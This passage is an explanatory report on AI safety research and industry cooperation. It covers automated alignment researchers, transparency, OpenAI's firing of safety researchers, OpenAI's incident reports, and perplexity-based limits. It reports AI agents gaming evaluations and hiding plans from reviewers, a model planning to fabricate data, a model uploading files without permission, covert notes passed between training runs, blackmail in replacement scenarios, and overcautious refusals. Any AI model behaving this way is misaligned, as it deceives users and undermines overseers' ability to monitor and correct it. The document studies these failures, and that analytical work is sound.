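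Researchers with funding can buy computing power, but they can't get access to an unreleased model unless its developer agrees. This limits outsiders much more than it limits the companies' own teams, and doubling the number of academics would not change it.

New ideas are also hard to get by hiring. When a problem has a clear test, each new researcher can try another method and see whether the score improves. But nobody yet has a reliable test of whether a model much smarter than its overseers is telling them the truth. A hundred more people running the existing tests might contribute little compared with one person who finds a better test.

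### Anthropic's automated researchers

Problems with clear tests are also the easiest to hand over to AI. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports how well AI agents did on ten such problems. Chen did the work through Anthropic's fellowship programme.

The ten failures were:

- sycophancy, or caving in to a user's mistaken belief;
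- complying with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards;
- obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output;
- seeking power;
- deception;
- making claims that a source doesn't support;
- social bias;
- violating privacy;
- reward hacking, or exploiting a proxy for the user's goal;
- concealing uncertainty.

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open-weight model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and was scored on three to five public tests. It then read the other agents' results and tried again, continuing for up to 48 hours. The rules banned copying behaviour from a stronger model, and a separate evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

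The score measured how far each method closed the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 26% to 96% of that gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on another test that the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had an average of 2.5 years' experience, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented and scored. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

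Anthropic reports the largest difference between the agents and the human researchers on deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. But the human figure is an average across six researchers' methods. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method performed 20% better than the best human proposal, which is a much smaller lead.

Chen and colleagues don't treat any of this as a direct comparison, because the agents tried roughly 150 methods for a failure and learned from each result, while the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

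Starting from human ideas didn't help the agents either. Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches that each began with a human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and both kinds did about equally well. A shortage of new human ideas probably wasn't what limited the agents on these problems. But the agents in both groups had read the published literature, so they were already relying on years of human work.

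The agents often used similar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published technique, which fits Trammell's concern about adding identical researchers. But more varied searches did not score better, and sharing results seemed to matter more. When Chen and colleagues stopped the agents from reading one another's findings on sycophancy, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though this was a single run.

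Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents built training data that imitated the tests or disguised a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. None of the cheating methods became a reported result, but these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and future agents might.

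In a more ambitious trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72%. The result is impressive, but the trial measured only the ten chosen failures.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning. They also suspect that researchers at frontier labs might have produced stronger ideas than the 28 people they paid to take part. The paper has a more cautious title than the original report on Anthropic's blog, which was called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

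We may learn little from the results about problems without a clear score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that people find hard to check. AI agents could make mistakes on these tasks that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. A developer would then train its next model with false confidence that it was safe. Adding agents could produce a larger amount of convincing but mistaken research, and people who can judge it would become more valuable.

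### AI labour and the owners of the computers

The number of human researchers may soon matter much less in areas where the agents' work can be checked. An agent in the August study cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. Running a thousand agents day and night for a year would cost about $35 million, about as much as 120 full-time researchers at $150 an hour. That doesn't include the cost of the chips on which the agents trained their models.

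Chandar and Frazier cite OpenAI's figure that agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days' work for every day worked by its median researcher. If safety staff get the same help, a team of 100 could do much more than it could two years ago. But colleagues who make models more capable get that help too, so safety's share of the work needn't grow. It might shrink, because gains in capability are usually easier to measure than gains in safety.

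Using many agents also has limits. Trammell points out that some experiments can't start until others finish, and that agents need ways to divide up their work and combine the results. This coordination should be easier for agents than for people in some respects, since a new copy can start with all the information the others have. But the tools available at any given time still limit how many agents can do useful work.

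Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated how strongly AI now speeds up AI research. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each one-point rise in a model's capability score would have to make research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimated that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents appeared, though this figure has been rising. This suggests that developers still depend on people and additional computing power.

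METR (2026) proposes a more practical way to compare human and AI labour, using the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become better value than AI agents. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, METR estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. A similar figure for safety research would show which problems still need more people, but calculating it would require a reliable measure of success.

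Cheap AI labour could help researchers outside the large developers. Anthropic has released the software that ran its automated researchers, so a university group with a few chips can now try hundreds of ideas on a small model. Such a group would have struggled to hire enough people to do that.

The same group couldn't have repeated the trial on the early version of Opus 4.8, because only Anthropic had that model. It also couldn't match a large developer's computing power, which agents need both to think and to run experiments. If agents do most of the research, the developers with the most computing power will have the most researchers, and each company's leaders will decide how many of them work on safety.

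The number of safety staff would then be a poor guide to a company's effort, and the share of computing power it gives to safety would be a better one. Cunningham and colleagues say one of the biggest unknowns in the field is how developers divide their research spending between staff, data and computing power. They think companies could feasibly publish this breakdown.

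## Whether secrecy slows safety research

The large developers publish safety frameworks, system cards, research papers and a few research tools. They don't publish how they divide their research budgets, most of their training data, the design of their strongest models or nearly all their records of how people use them. This secrecy slows safety research only if someone outside could have used the missing information to find a danger or a remedy sooner, and nobody has measured any such delay.

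*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of a rating led from Stanford, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each based on whether a company discloses a particular fact. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, while Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle.

Some of that fall comes from changes to the index. According to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), the index has new criteria, and three companies rated for the first time (Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI) pulled the average down. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

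A company can also lose points for hiding facts that have little to do with catastrophic risk, such as its energy use. Two gaps matter more for safety. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so a model might have scored well only because it was trained on the questions. Companies also often gave too little detail for others to repeat their tests.

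### What the companies write papers about

The companies have published at least some of their best safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with papers from six American universities. Other researchers had cited the safety and reliability work of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind more often than any of the universities' work in that area.

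Strauss and colleagues began with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They kept those with words such as "safety", "bias" or "evaluation" in the title or abstract, then had an OpenAI model check whether each paper was about safety or reliability. That left 1,178 papers, which a model sorted into eight categories. OpenAI got credit for half a paper if half of the paper's authors worked there.

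The companies concentrated increasingly on alignment and on testing models before release. Research on bias came mostly from universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched the full collection for words connected with eight kinds of risk that matter once people are using a product. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. Some of the results were:

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
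|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| False answers and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |
| All generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |

The companies lagged furthest behind the universities in research on misinformation and medicine. They did much better on false answers and coding errors, which paying customers notice. No paper on behaviour from either group dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although families had already sued the chatbot company Character.AI over harm to teenagers.

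The universities' 6% is also low, so corporate secrecy can't be the only explanation. Secrecy may still partly explain the universities' figure, because a psychologist studying how chatbots affect lonely people needs records of real conversations, which the companies hold. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give vetted academics samples of such records, with users' privacy protected, and to give accredited auditors deeper access. Under their proposal, the law would protect companies from some of the liability that disclosure might bring.

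The study has several weaknesses. A model sorted the papers using only their titles and abstracts. Strauss and colleagues didn't collect papers from Meta's own website, and they left out system cards, where developers report many of their tests for persuasion and other dangers. Their list of neglected risks also omits cyberattacks and biological weapons, which get a lot of attention from the companies. Counting papers doesn't show whether a company is ignoring a problem or studying it and keeping the results private.

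Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's output of public papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they cited reporting that the company may be publishing less for competitive reasons. But output also fell at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which secrecy at Google DeepMind wouldn't explain.

### Four levels of access

Outsiders' findings depend on how much access they have to a model. With an ordinary subscription, they can test what customers get. Faiz Surani and Daniel Ho of Stanford reported in 2024 that AI tools for legal research gave false information on at least one in six test questions. But they couldn't find out how often practising lawyers received and relied on false answers, because that would require the vendors' usage records.

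A programming interface lets researchers send a model thousands of questions automatically and sometimes train a customised version. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's customisation service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The customised model misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, for instance by saying that AI should enslave humanity. It gave bad answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. Betley's team couldn't use the interface to see what had changed inside GPT-4o, but OpenAI's researchers had access to the model's internals and reported a few months later that the training had strengthened a pattern of activity associated with villainous characters.

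When a developer releases a model's weights, outside researchers can study its internal workings. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues examined 13 open-weight chat models and found that a single direction in each model's internal activity largely controlled whether it refused a harmful request. When they removed that direction, the models mostly complied. They couldn't use the same method to check whether the strongest closed models had this weakness.

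Staff inside a company can study a model while it is still in training. When a task grows too long for a model's context window, the model writes a summary and continues from it. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, OpenAI found that 2.15% of the summaries it monitored in GPT-5.6 Sol's training contained instructions to hide mistakes or other misbehaviour, compared with 0.27% in GPT-6 Astra's. No outsider could have counted these. Secrecy limits insiders too. OpenAI's staff can't find out whether Claude does the same thing in training, since Anthropic also keeps its records private.

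Researchers don't always need more access. Betley's team found something important about a closed model without seeing inside it, and Surani and Ho needed only access to the product. Secrecy probably slows safety research most when a danger appears only in unreleased models, or when researchers need to know why a model behaves as it does.

### Open weights and copied answers

Arditi's finding helps explain why people disagree about open weights, because it can help researchers design sturdier safeguards but also lets anyone remove those a model already has.

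In July 2026 Microsoft organised an open letter defending open-weight models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that 235 companies and other organisations signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. The signatories argued that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", whereas many researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. They also warned that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

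Anthropic did not sign. Dario Amodei replied for the company three days later, warning that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks and that authoritarian governments might build stronger models than the United States. He added that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. Both sides had money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

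Suppose a university team finds a way to make an open-weight model explain how to produce a pathogen. The team can publish the flaw, train a corrected version and invite others to attack it without the developer's permission. But everyone who downloaded the old version still has it, and someone who wants the pathogen has no reason to update. If the same flaw were found in a model on Anthropic's servers, Anthropic could fix it for every user at once.

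The case for openness gets weaker as models get more dangerous. Releasing Gemma 2's weights gave researchers much to study but gave attackers little they didn't already have. If OpenAI released the weights of Astra, which it rates Critical for cybersecurity, a single copy without safeguards could for years help someone attack well-defended systems. Asawa and Gonzalez suggest letting trusted outsiders study a strong model over a secure connection. This would keep much of the scientific benefit without that risk, as long as the company couldn't cut the connection when it disliked the results.

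Open weights don't guarantee open research either. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let people download their main models, but they averaged 30 points in the transparency index, below the average for all 13 companies. Without the training data, an outsider can find out what such a model does but may struggle to explain how training produced that behavior.

The signatories also defended distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another model's answers. Amodei wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Companies understandably want to stop rivals from copying a model that cost billions, but a safety researcher who trains a small model on Claude's answers to study how unwanted behavior spreads can look much like one of those rivals.

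In the summer of 2026, Anthropic withdrew a policy of silently degrading answers for users who seemed to be training a competing model. The policy had worried researchers as well as competitors, because silently worse answers could lead a researcher to report a flaw that ordinary users never encounter, or to miss one that they do. If Anthropic had openly refused her request, she would have known to use another model. Even without that policy, researchers who study a model through an interface have to trust the company to supply the model it claims to supply.

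### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Safety researchers also learn by talking to one another. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute about contact with outsiders. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni was working with people at other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang had signed the July letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

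*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated by the Hindustan Times, later investigated the dismissals and traced the dispute to a question about model design. Over the summer, staff at some AI companies had discussed models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps. Developers might gain a more capable model but lose much of the chain of thought they read for signs of misbehaviour.

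Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to adopt such designs. In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Greenblatt was also helping METR analyse the agents' records, and Korbak discussed that work with him over OpenAI's Slack and the messaging app Signal.

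On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

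The researchers say the company gave them different explanations. Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026). Balesni says he was told in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies.

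OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership and board. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor frontier models, and to let its safety researchers keep talking to others in the field. They also asked for clear rules about such contact, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are", as quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three denied being The Information's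 source and said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

OpenAI replied the next day that it had not fired anyone for raising safety concerns. It said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in their letter. It did not say what the breach was. It later told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but said this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

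OpenAI's public statements contain no evidence that any of the three leaked anything, and Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters. The researchers have not shown that OpenAI fired them for advocating safety. OpenAI might be keeping quiet because the law or decency discourages it from publicly accusing former staff, or because it has no good accusation to make. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November, which counts against that fear but doesn't explain the firings.

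OpenAI also had a safety reason to keep the design secret. Pachocki worried about starting an industry-wide race towards models that nobody can monitor, and a detailed leak could help rivals join it.

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, and he is in a dispute with the company. But the dismissals could frighten researchers even if OpenAI was right about a leak. An OpenAI researcher who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't tell which conversations with METR could get her fired, so the easiest way to protect her job is to have fewer of them.

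The dispute also concerned model architecture, the subject that developers guard most closely. In its deal to give METR staff employee-like access, Anthropic still tells its employees not to share architectures, because of the risk of leaks. That protects a trade secret, but a model's architecture also helps determine whether anyone can read its reasoning. Outside researchers who can't learn the architecture may be unable to judge whether reading the model's reasoning, one of the main safeguards, still works.

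OpenAI can also restrict what evaluators tell the public. After researchers from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems in a pilot, OpenAI redacted some of their findings. According to IT之家's *三名被解雇的 OpenAI 安全研究员否认泄密，怀疑因推动 AI 透明度被针对*, the redactions covered nearly half of the final report.

### OpenAI's incident reports

In the weeks before the dismissals, OpenAI had started to publish more about its models' misbehaviour. On 16 September it set out its plans in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and released six incident reports. An incident can qualify for a report even if it caused no harm and fits no wider pattern, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI also plans to publish reports before it has fully fixed the problems they describe.

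The first six reports describe odd and specific failures. In one, an agent that couldn't find some historical financial data proposed, in a note to itself, to invent plausible figures and tell the user only if asked. Another model had worked out the correct answer to a question about large lakes but needed a web page to cite, so it uploaded its own file to the internet without permission. Agents in training also used an internal software store to pass notes between runs that OpenAI had assumed were independent. This could distort test results, because an agent might score well by using another agent's work.

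Reports like these can save other developers time. Anthropic, for example, can check whether Claude leaves itself similar notes without having to discover the problem first. But Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists 25 May as the discovery date for at least three of the six incidents, nearly four months before OpenAI published them. A rival training a similar model in June would have had to discover the same failures for itself. Faster publication under the new framework would shorten that delay.

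OpenAI said that decisions about AI's progress must rest on evidence that people outside the companies "can examine for themselves" (Martin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*). OpenAI's six incident reports only partly meet that standard, because the company chooses which incidents to describe and warned that the cases do not indicate how often such behaviour occurs.

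Outsiders can't check even the published rates. The share of summaries flagged by the monitor fell from 2.15% in GPT-5.6 Sol's training to 0.27% in Astra's. Astra may have tried to hide fewer mistakes, or it may have hidden them in ways the monitor missed. To find out which, a researcher would need the summaries and someone at OpenAI who was free to answer questions about them.

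## Whether rival companies can cooperate on safety

OpenAI's incident reports can help its rivals without requiring anything from them. Cooperation is harder when every participant has to give up staff time, secrets or speed. Since 2023 the large developers have managed several of the less demanding kinds of cooperation, but they have not yet agreed on the most demanding, a joint limit on how fast they make AI more capable.

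### From a small fund to each other's models

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to share safety practices, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum and some philanthropic donors set up a fund of just over $10 million for outside safety research, which is as much as Anthropic alone now spends on computing and infrastructure in a little over two hours.

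In March 2025 the Forum's members also agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Such an agreement should help most when one member discovers a new kind of failure. But it could not have helped much before the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's own incident leaders had not yet understood what its agents were doing.

To produce a joint paper, the companies had to give only some of their researchers' time. In July 2025, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta joined outside researchers to publish *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They warned that further training, or new designs that reason without words, could stop developers from monitoring models by reading their chains of thought. They asked developers to measure how readable their models' reasoning is, publish the results, and consider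 them before training or releasing a model.

OpenAI has since published such results, including the unwelcome ones for GPT-6.2 Astra, although the paper did not oblige anyone to do so. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was among those who wrote it, as were Korbak, Balesni and Wang, the three researchers whom OpenAI fired in 2026 after a dispute that began with this question.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed. They published the results that August as *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, including requests about biological weapons, but that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Claude Opus 4 overall. OpenAI found that Claude refused up to 70%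 of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, so it made few false claims but was often unhelpful. OpenAI's o3 answered more questions but also got more wrong.

Models from both Anthropic and OpenAI sometimes attempted blackmail in staged scenarios in which an operator was about to replace them. Each company published faults in its rival's models and let its rival do the same. Around that time, Anthropic also cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking the terms of use, but said it would still allow safety testing. So this kind of cooperation can continue during a commercial dispute, at least when it involves models that anyone can already buy.

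Unreleased models are more sensitive, and rivals have found it easier to show them to a third party than to each other. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chain of thought. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one using only the confidential information the companies agreed to disclose.

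In July 2026 AI company employees called for tools to slow automated AI development in *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter with more than 1,300 signatories. The letter did not create those tools or commit any company to using them, but the signatories had some power over their employers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that any deal between the companies would also need to satisfy their top scientists, some of whom have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

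### Evaluators with badges and laptops

Two months after the letter, Dario Amodei gave his essay almost the same phrase as its title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, summarises the essay's three stages. Outside evaluators would first work inside each company, then developers in the United States and other democracies would coordinate, and eventually other countries, including China, would join them.

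The first stage makes the later ones more feasible. If OpenAI promised to hold back a model, Anthropic would want someone other than OpenAI to confirm that it had. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes Amodei's proposal to give evaluators "desks in our offices, access badges, and company laptops". Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Altman followed within a day. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of Amodei's plan within hours.

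Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out what such a promise should mean. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks companies to choose independent evaluators, include several organisations with different expertise, let them publish their findings, protect them from retaliation, and give them the same access as highly privileged employees. It also says evaluators should be able to speak to staff in private and contact the board directly.

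By December, Anthropic had come closer to these conditions than OpenAI. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

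These terms were hard to negotiate. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

Anthropic's choice of Accenture is harder to reconcile with the researchers' conditions. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. The letter says evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer, but in December 2025 Accenture announced a partnership to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude. A critical report on Claude could hurt Accenture's sales.

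OpenAI's four assessors have narrower tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether training rewarded models for undermining OpenAI's safeguards, whether the models have tried to do so, and whether OpenAI could detect their reasoning if they did. METR will start with a single training run. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, though Zvi notes that a longer assessment should follow in early 2027. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

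Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. For example, if an engineer says her team ignored an alert, but Apollo can't find the alert in the records and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo may tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something but not what the engineer said.

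In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that the industry had no standards for this kind of work. Its programme improves on testing finished models from outside, but a rival could not yet rely on it to confirm that OpenAI was keeping a promise to slow down.

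Even wide access leaves a conflict between checking a company and protecting its secrets. METR's November study of Anthropic, which began before the embedded programme, estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but Anthropic removed the details of what was driving the increase. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and that sharing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That is a fair safety argument, and it also favours measures that show how far a company has progressed without revealing its methods.

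### OpenAI's shared measure

On 22 November Pachocki proposed one such measure. In a post for OpenAI called *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he published scores for the company's models going back to GPT-3.5 and suggested that developers use the same measure to set common limits.

The score describes how well a model predicts text after pre-training. The model reads one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. For a text of N tokens:

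log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 80% and 10%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average, the score, is 1.07. A lower score means better predictions. The third token adds most to the score because the model gave it the lowest probability.

Perplexity is e raised to that average, or about 2.9 here. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.9 equally likely tokens. A model choosing among ten equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of 10, and one that always predicted the next token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

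OpenAI doesn't state which logarithm it uses. But Pachocki treats log-perplexity as equivalent to cross-entropy loss, which AI researchers normally calculate with natural logarithms, so the conversions below assume those. With base-2 logarithms, GPT-3.5's perplexity would be 2.0 instead of 2.7.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
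| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.3 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further leaps | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

The last column is a geometric mean. All the scores come from samples of OpenAI's internal code that the company kept out of training. Small improvements in prediction accompanied very large changes in what the models could do, from fluent conversation to solving mathematical problems that people had failed to solve.

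Pachocki proposes two kinds of cooperation. Before anyone uses a model in the 0.68–0.70 range, developers would agree on how to evaluate such models and how to attack one another's safety cases for them. They would also set a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that nobody would cross until researchers reached a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. They would then agree on the next limit.

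He considers this urgent because AI may soon improve pre-training. In his experience with mathematics, results suddenly arrived one after another, so he thinks a similar run of discoveries about training could come as soon as 2027. He doubts that alignment and monitoring would improve fast enough to keep up.

A limit on perplexity, unlike a limit on computing power, accounts for the gain when a company finds a way to train an equally good model with half the chips. This is a practical concern, since METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Developers can also measure perplexity before they know everything a model can do, and the score remains useful after models master a particular exam.

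Such an agreement should also be fairly easy to check. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to stop at 0.70 on a text that an evaluator kept secret from both. The evaluator could run each new model on the text and report its score without learning how the company had trained it. Earlier models of competition suggest that a promise to slow down works better when rivals can see whether a company is keeping it.

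But Pachocki's proposal lacks most of the terms an agreement would need. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* cites Reuters as noting that he had not specified the safety milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. He also did not propose a first limit or a date. Choosing the limit would be difficult because, as Pachocki himself says, nobody can say which abilities will appear at which score. He adds that smaller improvements will mean larger leaps in ability as models approach the unknown point where they can't get any better at predicting text.

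### What the score misses

Companies can't directly compare their current scores, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte file equally well, each with a total negative log-likelihood of 200. If OpenAI's model splits the file into 250 tokens, it scores 0.80 per token. If Anthropic's splits it into 200, it scores 1.00 and looks much worse.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has suggested dividing by the number of bytes instead of tokens, which would remove this difference and give both models about 0.29 bits per byte. Choosing the text would still be a problem, because a model trained mostly on code will do better on code than one trained mostly on novels, and OpenAI's models may have an advantage on OpenAI's own code. Any company that obtained the test could also train on it.

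Perplexity measured this way also doesn't reflect most of what happens after pre-training. A model that reasons step by step can solve problems that its base model cannot, but learning to reason doesn't lower the base model's perplexity. Zvi points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's score might therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in reasoning during those years.

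A perplexity limit could even push companies towards reinforcement learning, which they could still use to make models more capable. During that stage of training, OpenAI had sometimes rewarded its research model for getting round restrictions. Pachocki says that limits should include other measurements, but he hasn't proposed any.

Microsoft gave the most concrete response. With OpenAI's permission, it tested MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's text and published a score of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The scores are directly comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer. But Microsoft is OpenAI's longtime partner, and Suleyman called its access to the test a special case, so its participation is weak evidence about whether Anthropic or Google would join.

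Altman called OpenAI's post the most important thing the company had published in a while. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed it and hoped other companies would publish their scores too. Google DeepMind researchers cautioned that a low score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Zarkesh thought Amodei's brief mention of it was dismissive, and Zvi says Anthropic prefers to measure capabilities directly but has not named a specific alternative.

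### Competition law, distrust and investors

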